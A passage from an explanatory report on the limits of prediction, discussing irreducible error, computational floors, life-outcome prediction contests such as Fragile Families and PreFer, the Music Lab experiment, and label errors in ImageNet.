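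Machine-learning researchers use the same words less consistently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, warns that "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers to uncertainty about a model's fitted parameters, which more training data would reduce, while physicists worry about whether the physical theory itself is right. *Position* (2025) describes a related disagreement over models that are too simple. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains even with infinite data. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve would. This report defines the floor as the minimum error over every possible rule, so the floor excludes the straight line's misfit, which is avoidable.

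### A hidden seed

Defining the floor as a minimum over every possible rule causes trouble when the outcomes come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, going through all 16 possible numbers before repeating. If numbers of 8 or more count as heads and the rest as tails, the sequence begins tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails.

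A forecaster who knows the rule but not the seed has a Brier floor of 0.25 on the first toss. Each result then rules out some seeds. After five tosses only one seed remains, whatever the results were, and from then on the floor is zero.

Cryptographic generators have far more possible seeds. A seed with 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a computer testing a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Cryptographers design these generators so that no known method is much faster. A few hundred results would still be consistent with only one seed, as five were in the toy version, but nobody could find it.

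The floor as defined so far is then zero, because some rule maps those few hundred results to the next one. Yet nobody can run that rule, and every real forecaster will average about 0.25. To describe their position, the minimum has to cover only the rules they can actually compute, a set *C*:

$$L^*_C(\mathcal{I}) = \min_{f \in C}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(f(\mathcal{I}),\,Y)\,]$$

This computational floor is never below the ordinary one. More computing power can lower it even when the information stays the same.

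The generator involves no chance, so anyone who reserves "aleatoric" for chance in the process must call uncertainty about the next toss entirely epistemic, even though no feasible amount of data or effort would make the toss easier to forecast. Anyone who follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen can call that uncertainty aleatoric for an outsider, but must add that whoever holds the seed can predict the toss perfectly. This second usage makes sense if "aleatoric" describes the forecaster's position rather than the toss.

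*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to equating missing knowledge with reducible uncertainty, a habit it traces from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen through two influential machine-learning papers. It cites a study of neural networks with more parameters than the data can determine. In a simple version, a forecast depends only on the sum of two parameters. Data can determine the sum but never the individual parameters, so some ignorance is permanent, but it doesn't harm the forecasts. Ignorance of a seed may be just as permanent, and it does ruin the forecasts.

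Real data that look like noise may still be predictable. The Mersenne Twister, a random number generator that Python has long used, passes most ordinary tests of randomness, but someone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can calculate its internal state and predict the rest. Anyone who didn't know that method would take the sequence for noise, but their failure to predict it would not be evidence that it was random.

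Calculation also has limits in principle. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future even Laplace's all-knowing demon could not know. The standard way to get such a result is to design a physical system that can carry out any computation. Asking whether the system will ever reach a given state is then like asking whether a computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer that. Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) similarly claims that no algorithm can verify in every case how far ahead its own predictions can reach. These results matter less for ordinary forecasts, which have a deadline, because the demon can run the system forward step by step and see whether it reaches the state by then.

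### One event, many groups

A generator can run again with a new seed, but a particular election or pregnancy happens once. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of its outcome from other cases, and the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses.

Suppose a 35-year-old Dutch woman lives with her partner and doesn't expect to have another child. Her estimated chance of having one within three years depends on which group she is compared with, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) uses population records in which about 15% of residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023. But in a smaller survey, only 12 of 337 partnered women who did not expect another child (3.6%) had one within three years. Accounting for her age, health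 and method of contraception would each change the figure again.

Choosing ever narrower groups doesn't solve the problem. With only 337 women to count, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%, and each detail added to the group's definition leaves fewer women. The narrowest possible group contains only her, and its rate is either 0% or 100%.

Physics settles the choice for the radioactive atom, because all atoms of the same isotope have the same chance of decaying and no further detail tells them apart. Nothing comparable exists for pregnancies or elections. People who think the process itself involves chance may be right about this woman's case, but they cannot say what her true probability is.

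The question is easier on the relative view, which groups everyone who looks the same to the forecaster. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people "observationally identical" if they share the same values on every variable in use. The best forecast for squared error is then the group's average outcome. The drawback is that the probability depends on the group and the information set, so her doctor and a national statistician can give different figures and both be right.

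Researchers sometimes describe a probability that depends on the available information as if it were a property of the event. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct the forecasts of larger ones. They define the "ground-truth" probability as the chance of a "yes" given the text of the question, so it could be different for a forecaster who had read more. Yet they attribute to real-world events an irreducible randomness "inherent to the event itself". Nobody can check the ground-truth probability against a frequency, because each event in their data happens only once.

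### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on life outcomes. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, and scientists have published more than 750 articles using its data. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the data to run a prediction contest. They released 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They also released six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families and asked contestants to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

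They received valid entries from 160 teams. The score was *R*², which compares a forecast's squared error with that of predicting the average every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the forecast}}{\text{squared error of predicting the average}}$$

An *R*² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Slides from the US child-health institute NICHD report best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes (the child's grit, eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training). For grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, the winning forecast reduced the typical error from about 0.65 to 0.59.

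The figures for different outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of families in the training data had experienced eviction, compared with 21% for a layoff and 23% for job training. Forecasting a 6% chance of eviction for every family already gives a Brier score of 0.056, and an *R*² of 0.05 would improve it only to about 0.054.

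Most of the extra data did little to improve the predictions. Salganik and colleagues built a benchmark with just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse.

The entries' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades.

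The teams' shared failure is what we would expect if they had reached the floor for these data. But they could also have failed together because they all learned from the same families, about 2,100 at most, which is very few for 12,942 variables. The results therefore show how well people could predict in 2017 with that sample, and the floor may be considerably lower. Sara McLanahan, who led the contest with Salganik, said in an article from Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

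### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues went back to the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They focused on grades, for which the irreducible error is the spread in grades among children who are identical in the data.

The researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's forecast. The main interviewer did not know how each child had done.

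Some surprises came from events after age 9, when the data ended. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, moved his lessons from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he got 1.75 that term. His mother stopped him from taking lessons in the basement, and his grades recovered.

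Other surprises came from facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents supplied an address that let her enrol in a better school. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

The survey also recorded some facts too crudely. At age 9, Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described fights, being thrown out of the house and calls to the police. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

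These stories are good evidence that such causes exist but weak evidence of how much each contributes. The families knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find a reason for a bad year afterwards. Other children lost a parent and kept up their grades, and 40 interviews cannot show how many.

Each family in the interviews seemed to need a different extra question, and the interviews did not turn up a short list that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Adding all the questions would give the model more parameters to estimate. A model with 1,000 variables that allows each pair to interact already has 500,500 parameters, far too many to estimate from a few thousand families. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions from long-running surveys to usually be poor.

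They use "irreducible" only in the relative sense, to mean irreducible with the data available. Charles's move to the basement adds to irreducible error because it happened after the forecast date, and the neighbour's help adds to it because nobody asked about it. Laplace's intellect would have known about both, but a slightly longer questionnaire would have revealed only the neighbour's help.

### The limit nobody can recognise

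Two demographers at Oxford think that even this careful use of the word invites a mistake. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, open with Laplace's intellect and then divide the error of a single prediction into four parts. Let *x* be a perfect set of inputs, perfectly measured, and *y* the true outcome. Let *x<sub>o</sub>* and *y<sub>o</sub>* be the versions that researchers actually record. Write *f*(*x* | *y*) for the forecast that a model makes from inputs *x* after training on outcomes *y*, and *f*\* for the true relationship, so that the true outcome is *f*\*(*x*) plus a chance amount *ε*. The error is then

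$$\underbrace{f(x_o \mid y_o) - f(x \mid y_o)}_{\text{errors in the inputs}} + \underbrace{f(x \mid y_o) - f(x \mid y)}_{\text{errors in recorded outcomes}}$$
$$+\ \underbrace{f(x \mid y) - f^*(x)}_{\text{model error}} - \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{chance}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the forecast minus the true outcome. Suppose a model predicts a grade average of 3.0 for a child who gets 2.4. With perfect inputs, it would have predicted 2.8. If it had also been trained on accurate grades, it would have predicted 2.7. The true relationship gives 2.5. The error of 0.6 then consists of 0.2 from the inputs, 0.1 from the recorded grades, 0.2 from the model and 0.1 from chance. The parts can also have opposite signs, so correcting one can make a forecast worse.

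A researcher sees only the total of 0.6. Finding the 2.8, the 2.7 and the 2.5 would require perfect data or the true relationship, which nobody has. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know whether all the remaining error is due to chance. An outcome that is hard to predict today may become easy to predict with new kinds of data. Their example is epigenetic measurements, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work and have only recently become practical. They worry that calling life outcomes unpredictable will discourage work that could help people, although they accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random and some data impossible to collect.

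The scheme sets no cutoff date for the perfect inputs. Her father's later death may belong to chance if *x* includes only facts available when Bella was 9, but it is an unmeasured input if *x* can include anything in the universe at any time. Yan and Rahal say that chance plays a smaller part in someone's vote at the next election than in their vote three elections from now, which makes sense only if the inputs have a date. Once the date is fixed and the permitted inputs are listed, *x* becomes an information set and chance becomes the ordinary floor on error.

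Their argument is strong against the unqualified claim that an outcome is unpredictable, but much weaker against a claim about stated data. Suppose a researcher claims that no forecast based on the Fragile Families variables can have an *R*² above 0.25 for grades. One model that reliably scored 0.30 on new families would refute the claim. Supporting it is harder because no two families match on all 12,942 variables, so nobody can observe how much grades vary among identical families. Many families do match on the four benchmark variables, and the spread of their children's grades directly estimates the lowest error possible with those variables.

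*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines irreducible error for a stated set of inputs and uses this floor to guide further research. If a theory's error is far above the floor, researchers should look for patterns they have missed in the inputs they already have, and if it is close to the floor, they should look for new inputs. Yan and Rahal could accept this, since they too say that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets" and object to leaving out that condition.

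### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Fragile Families results left open whether a much larger sample would have helped. A Dutch contest called PreFer has since tested this, and Sivak and colleagues, including Yan and Rahal, wrote its main report. The 147 researchers who took part used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child in the next three years. Some used the LISS survey, which asks people about their health, values and plans but had known outcomes for only 1,382 people. Others used government registers on all 5.9 million residents aged 18 to 45, including their income, education, housing and family networks.

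The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. F1 is low if either share is low, and higher is better. It is not a proper score, and it depends on how common births are in the sample.

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best register model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
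| Best survey model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Survey, plans to have children only | – | – | 0.64 |
| Survey, basic demographics only | – | – | 0.25 |

Part of the survey model's lead arose because births were more common in its sample, 22% against 15%. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the model's F1 fell to 0.63, and with only 395 people in the test group, the remaining difference could be due to chance. In a fairer comparison, with both models tested on the same people, the survey model's squared error was 0.03 lower, even though it was trained on about 1,000 people instead of millions.

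The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they wanted children. That item alone gave an F1 of 0.64, which most of the survey entries failed to beat. When Sivak and colleagues removed it and retrained two models, performance fell substantially. In the registers, training on more than 100,000 people hardly improved results. A large language model and another neural network trained on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method based on decision trees. However, adding the register model's forecasts as an input raised the F1 of a comparable survey model from 0.63 to 0.68, so the best score with the survey variables alone was not a limit on predicting births.

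As part of PreFer, Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much error chance alone would cause. They simulated people whose outcomes depended only on age, whether they had a partner, whether they wanted a child within three years, and luck. Couples who wanted a child started trying at once. The simulation then drew at random how fertile each person was, the month of conception and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. It also assigned a few births to couples who did not want a child, to represent failed contraception. A simple model given the three non-random facts then predicted the births, so all its errors came from the simulated luck.

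If failed contraception accounts for 1% of births, the highest possible F1 is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, these figures fall to 0.86 and 0.88. The best survey model would need to raise its recall from 66% to 83% to reach an F1 of 0.86, or to 99% to reach 0.94, without losing precision.

The range is a ceiling only for the simulated world. Some of what the simulation treats as luck is knowable, because genes and the environment affect fertility and a medical test could reveal part of the difference between couples. This could make the ceiling too low. The simulation also leaves out real couples separating, changing their minds or putting off trying, which could make it too high. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think the ceiling is more likely too high than too low. They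 add that much of the biological chance is "likely irreducible in practice", since removing it would take data on individual cycles and cells that will probably never be available. This is close to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, in which uncertainty counts as irreducible when the modeller doesn't foresee a way to reduce it.

*Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, an earlier summary by two of the organisers (Sivak and Stulp, 2026), suggests that the modest results may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The contest doesn't support so strong a claim, because the best forecasts were well short of the simulated ceiling and nobody knows how much of the gap is due to missing data and how much to luck that the simulation left out.

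### The same songs in eight worlds

Each of these children and couples has only one life, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this problem by running several copies of the same online market. In the experiment, usually called Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

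Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads, and drew its visitors from the same pool.

The worlds produced different hits. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. On average, a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the visitors who saw no counts. Any two groups of listeners will differ a little by luck, so the larger difference between worlds shows that seeing other people's choices added to the variation. When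 the experimenters made popularity more prominent by listing songs in order of downloads, the results became more unequal and less predictable.

In an invented example, a song's share of downloads in the eight worlds is 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 12%. A record company that had to forecast one figure before launch, without knowing which world it was in, would minimize its mean squared error by forecasting the average, 4%. Its root-mean-square error would still be about 3.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only the last world would see a hit and would probably look for an explanation in the song. One history isn't enough to tell whether a forecast of 4% was a mistake or the best possible. With eight, researchers can directly measure how much outcomes vary when the starting information is the same. Repeated outcomes can serve the same purpose in other fields.

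Salganik, Dodds and Watts call this unpredictability "inherent" because learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. That is true of facts about the participants as a group, which differed between worlds only by chance. But Laplace's intellect would also know which teenagers were about to enter each world, in what order and in what mood, and could presumably predict the hits. The experiment shows that the error floor was above zero for anyone with only the kind of information a record company could have before a launch, but it can't show that there is chance in nature. The effect may be a different size in real markets, where social influence is probably stronger but companies also know how a band's earlier songs sold.

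The minimum forecasting error can fall once the market opens. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity rankings that participants saw, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Early download counts influence later ones, so a forecaster who waits for the early counts has information about a song's success that nobody could have obtained by listening to it.

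## Why full accuracy is a meaningful target in image recognition

People who build image classifiers can reasonably aim for 100% accuracy, because a person can tell whether a photograph shows a cat by looking at it. Even an ideal forecaster can't expect a perfect score, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A record company that wants to know which song will be a hit, for example, has to wait for listeners to choose.

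### The argument

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category from a fixed list. Testers compare its choice with a label that people gave the picture. The pixels are the classifier's information set, and the label corresponds to the outcome in forecasting.

The probability that a clear photograph shows a cat, given its pixels, is either 100% or 0%, so an ideal classifier makes no errors on such pictures. An ideal forecaster still makes errors, because the outcome usually hasn't happened yet or is hidden.

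In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an image contains a cat has a deterministic answer, while future events are random. For this reason, they don't grade AI forecasters by their share of right answers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, similarly distinguishes perception from the prediction of social outcomes such as crime or job performance. Narayanan attributes the rapid progress in perception to the lack of any "uncertainty or ambiguity" in tasks such as face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or don't.

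A floor of zero means little in practice unless someone can work out the right answer. People can do this for clear photographs, though not for the cryptographic number generator. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues note in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) that people make very few errors on high-resolution pictures when the categories don't overlap. A classifier that mistakes a clear picture of a truck for a ship has made an avoidable error.

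The obvious objection is that classifiers don't reach 100% either.

### Why ImageNet scores stop near 91%

ImageNet is the best-known test of image recognition. Researchers test models on its validation set of 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "tennis ball" or a particular breed of dog. By 2022 the best models matched the label about 91% of the time and further gains were small, so the remaining 9% looks like an error floor.

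Much of the remaining error in image recognition comes from the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels and asked five people about each one. They confirmed errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's labels, which is a minimum because nobody checked the images that the program did not flag.

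Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Their annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once and gave each object every label that applied. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing on the list. One photograph labelled "pier" actually shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

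If these new labels are right, a classifier that named only things in the picture would score at most 88% on the original labels. But *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) lists a model that scored 91.0%, so that model must have matched a wrong label on at least 3% of the images. It could match them because its training images contained similar mistakes, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduce such systematic errors more than smaller ones. The last few points of an ImageNet score therefore partly reflect how well a model imitates the original labellers.

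The best of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, scores 91.4% on the new labels. This counts any valid label as correct and leaves out images that have none. The average hides large differences:

| Images | Share of all images | EVA-02 accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 57% | 96.9% |
| One valid label, different from the original | 6% | 35.6% |
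| Several valid labels, including the original | 31% | 96.7% |
| Several valid labels, not including the original | 3% | 29.8% |
| No valid label | 4% | – |

When an image has one valid label and the old and new labels agree, the model's error rate is about 3% instead of 9%. These images are probably easier than average, because two groups of people are more likely to agree about an easy picture.

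The low scores where the labels disagree have at least two causes. Many of these pictures are hard, for example because they show one of two similar species. EVA-02 also learned from ImageNet's own labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, is much less accurate overall (77.6%), but it gets 46% of the images in the table's second row right, while EVA-02 gets 36%. This suggests that some of EVA-02's errors come from bad training labels rather than unclear pictures.

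Images with several objects created a different problem. One photograph of a desk shows a computer mouse, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a window shade, but its only original label was "computer mouse". Volkov and colleagues explain that the label typically came from the search query that had found the picture. A classifier therefore had to predict a query it wasn't given, much as the outsider had to guess whether the official had signed the order. The error floor was real for a classifier given only the pixels, but it came from a badly posed question, and accepting any valid label removes it.

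### The images that every classifier misses

If ImageNet has irreducible error, it should show up in the images that are hardest to classify. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 images (3.8% of the set) that 66 classifiers all got wrong and checked them against the labels from Volkov and colleagues. Excluding a few images on which the annotators were unsure, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images counted the same way.

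Wrong labels are especially common among these images because every classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong if the label is "pier". A labelling mistake can therefore make an easy picture look impossible to classify. For 71% of these images, at least one of the 66 classifiers had named something that was in the picture.

Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% (204 images, or 0.4% of the whole set) showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers classified correctly.

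Error can fall below even that 0.4%. All 66 classifiers learned from ImageNet's labels, so they may fail on the same images. Guo also tested 36 other models on 41 images that all 66 had missed and whose labels were confirmed by two separate relabelling projects. The 36 models got 25% right on average, and the best got 49%. With 1,000 categories to choose from, luck can't explain these scores, so at least some of the images contain enough information to identify the object.

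In an expert review, Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong model had made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, after allowing for multiple labels. They judged that 44% were not clear mistakes. For example, the model had answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". They judged about 40% of the 378 real mistakes to be obvious to anyone who knew the categories, so the model had not yet reached the lowest possible error rate. They turned 68 of the obvious mistakes into a test on which they believe a perfect score is possible. The four models they had used to choose the pictures got at most 24 right, but another recent model got 42.

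People don't score 100% either. On a sample of 1,000 images, the best human labeller got 99.0% of the objects right but only 95.4% of the animals and other organisms, and the best model was more accurate overall. The human errors on organisms are weak evidence of how much error is unavoidable, since someone who can't tell two breeds of dog apart may not know enough about dogs.

Checking accuracy is now the harder problem, because the two relabelling projects disagree on 14% of the images about whether the original label is right. Researchers can't use these labels to distinguish a classifier that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time. The labels from Volkov and colleagues also have known weaknesses. Their annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw suggestions from AI models as they worked, which may have swayed them.

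But this uncertainty shrinks when people look at an image again, whereas looking again at a coin before the toss would not help anyone predict how it will land. In an earlier test on difficult images, the same research group asked its annotators to reconsider cases where the AI model GPT-4o had given a different answer, and they accepted the model's answer about half the time.

### How test builders removed unclear pictures

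The argument so far applies to clear photographs, which make up an unusually large share of image tests. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that the builders of popular tests deliberately left out doubtful pictures. ImageNet's builders required several people to agree before they accepted an image. The labellers of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, were told that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out.

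This kind of filter can remove most ambiguous pictures. Suppose three people label each picture, and a picture stays in the test only if all three agree. If 99% of people would call it a cat and 1% a dog, it stays in 97% of the time. If people are evenly split between the two, it stays in only 25% of the time, and with ten labellers that falls to 0.2%.

Aitchison used two sets of pictures from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 human classifications each. One set was chosen at random, and the other was filtered to keep the galaxies on which people agreed most. The same kind of neural network was far more accurate on the filtered set. Part of the gap may arise because clear galaxies are also easier to learn from, but the result is a reason not to treat ImageNet's low error rates as typical of all pictures.

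### Pictures that leave the answer open

Shrinking a photograph discards information, which can raise the error floor. For their dataset, CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgements on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, about 51 for each. They chose CIFAR-10 for this study of human disagreement partly because its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, only a few brown smudges may distinguish a deer from a horse, and people sometimes split between two answers. If several kinds of animal could have produced the same smudges, no classifier can always identify the animal correctly.

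These votes are useful for estimating the Bayes error, but disagreement between people is not itself irreducible error. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) used a model to find the CIFAR-10H pictures with the most inherent ambiguity. Most were of poor quality or otherwise unclear, but one, of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear enough, and people had still disagreed about it. The irreducible error for the whole collection also seems to be low. Guo reports that the most common human answer differs from the official label for only 0.8% of the pictures.

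Full-size photographs can be ambiguous too. One ImageNet picture was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder, an American species that evolved to look very similar. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The pixels don't show who took the picture. A snake specialist might still recognise the species from its scales, in which case a good enough classifier could too. If the visible parts of the two snakes are indistinguishable, every classifier has the same minimum error rate, and the best it can do is assign a probability to each species.

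Another photograph shows white cream on a woman's skin. She is on a beach in a bikini and a sun hat, so the annotators chose "sunscreen". In a similar picture with a festival in the background, they chose body paint. Volkov and colleagues admit that either answer could fit either picture and call their choice an "educated guess". Cream on a beach is usually sunscreen, so the annotators were relying on a base rate, as a forecaster would.

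Some pictures that seem ambiguous can be labelled correctly from the clues they contain and general knowledge. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed an image of a yellow car with no taxi sign, which a model had called a taxi. They recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found photographs of that city's taxis with the same type of car and number plate. There is no limit to the general knowledge a classifier can use, so the taxi image adds nothing to the error floor. The snake image may add something, because the fact that confirmed its label was specific to that photograph and was not visible in it.

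Narayanan lists diagnosis from medical scans among the perception tasks. That fits a sharp scan of a broken arm, but not a blurred one that shows a shadow on a lung. Suppose that 30% of patients whose scans look like this have a tumour. A doctor or program that has only the scan lacks the information to tell which patients those are, just as the outsider couldn't tell whether the official had signed the order, and can't expect to be wrong less than 30% of the time. Reading the same scan more skilfully wouldn't lower that minimum, though a sharper scan or a biopsy would.

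### Whether the input determines the answer

A task's error floor is zero exactly when the input determines the answer. The blurred scan doesn't determine the answer, so the task has a floor above zero even though it concerns the present.

Some forecasts have very little irreducible error. A forecaster can safely give a probability very close to 100% that a total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027, because the present positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon leave practically no other possibility. But months in advance, nobody can forecast whether clouds will hide that eclipse from someone in Cádiz much better than by using the usual frequency of cloud there in August.

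| Question | Does the answer exist yet? | Does the input determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this clear photograph show a cat? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this blurred scan show a tumour? | Yes | No |
| Will there be an eclipse on 2 August 2027? | No | Almost completely |
| Will clouds hide it in Cádiz? | No | No |

*A sneak peek into the book*, from AI Snake Oil, suggests a different dividing line. It argues that predictions about people's lives have no "ground truth", or correct answer to compare them with, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. But the outcome usually becomes known later, and researchers can then score the forecast as they would score a label. The forecaster lacks information when making the prediction, as does the doctor with the blurred scan.

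The input can also partly determine the answer. Catt points to Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that converts the uncertainty left by the input into a minimum error rate. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the information leaves an average of 0.746 bits of uncertainty per question. By Fano's inequality, any method must get at least 21% of the answers wrong, though the exact minimum in that example is 29%. The calculation would be the same if the questions were about blurred photographs instead of football matches and elections.

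### What this changes about reading a score

On clear pictures with good labels, the error rate directly measures progress because the lowest achievable rate is close to zero. A classifier that goes from 4% errors to 2% has eliminated about half of its avoidable mistakes.

Suppose instead that a forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.18. That eliminates two-thirds of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.17, but only about 13% if the floor is 0.05. We therefore can't tell from the score alone how much avoidable error remains.

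A scale with a perfect score at the top can be especially misleading. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one from the forecasting site Metaculus, on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0 and one who is always certain and right gets 100. The ideal forecaster in the 100-question example would average only about 25, which would be a poor result on an image test but is the highest anyone could expect here.

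Forecasters therefore need a baseline to compare their scores with, and the simplest is the base rate. Yang and colleagues use prices from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 80 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 80%. A model that beats these prices over many questions has some skill that the market lacks.

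Without a baseline for each type of question, an average score can hide what a forecaster did well. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half concern rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the rest, and gets about 0.10. The second has the better (lower) average, although the first was perfect on half of the test. Forecasting 5% for every rare event would already score 0.0475 on those questions, so even perfect forecasts of them hardly change the average.

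Some researchers adjust for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from its Brier score, which makes it fairer to compare people who answered different questions. But neither this adjustment nor a baseline shows how much better anyone could do, because a question can also seem difficult when every forecaster so far has missed something.

A tie at the top of a forecasting contest doesn't prove that the entrants have reached the lowest possible error, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. The 66 image classifiers also failed on the same images, and when researchers looked at those images again, they found that most of the failures were labelling mistakes. Rereading the information behind a forecast may reveal a missed clue, but it can't show that there was none to find, so researchers have to estimate the lowest possible error in other ways.

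## Estimating the floor from data

The error floor depends on the true probabilities of the outcomes, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore infer it from evidence such as the scores of existing forecasters, disagreement among people who label the same item, or the way errors shrink as models grow. Some methods give an upper bound on the floor, others give a lower bound, and a few can overestimate or underestimate it.

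### Scores that someone has already achieved

No forecast has an expected score below the floor, so any forecaster's expected score is an upper bound on the floor. If a program reads X-rays with a true error rate of 4%, the Bayes error for those X-rays is at most 4%. This holds even if nobody understands how the program works.

A test only estimates the true error rate, however. A program that makes 40 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays could easily have a true rate a little above 4%, so we can conclude only that the floor is very probably below 5.5%. Contest winners' scores need more caution because they partly reflect luck. If 100 programs all have a true error rate of 5% and make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will typically show an error of about 3.3% on a test of 1,000 items. The floor could be higher than that, so 3.3% isn't a safe upper bound. Testing the winner again on new items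 removes this bias.

Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier with error rate *E* shows only that the Bayes error is between 0 and *E*. A plateau in error rates does not narrow that range, because everyone might be missing the same clue. To say that the floor is at least some figure, researchers need an assumption about where the errors come from.

### Averaging the uncertainty in labels

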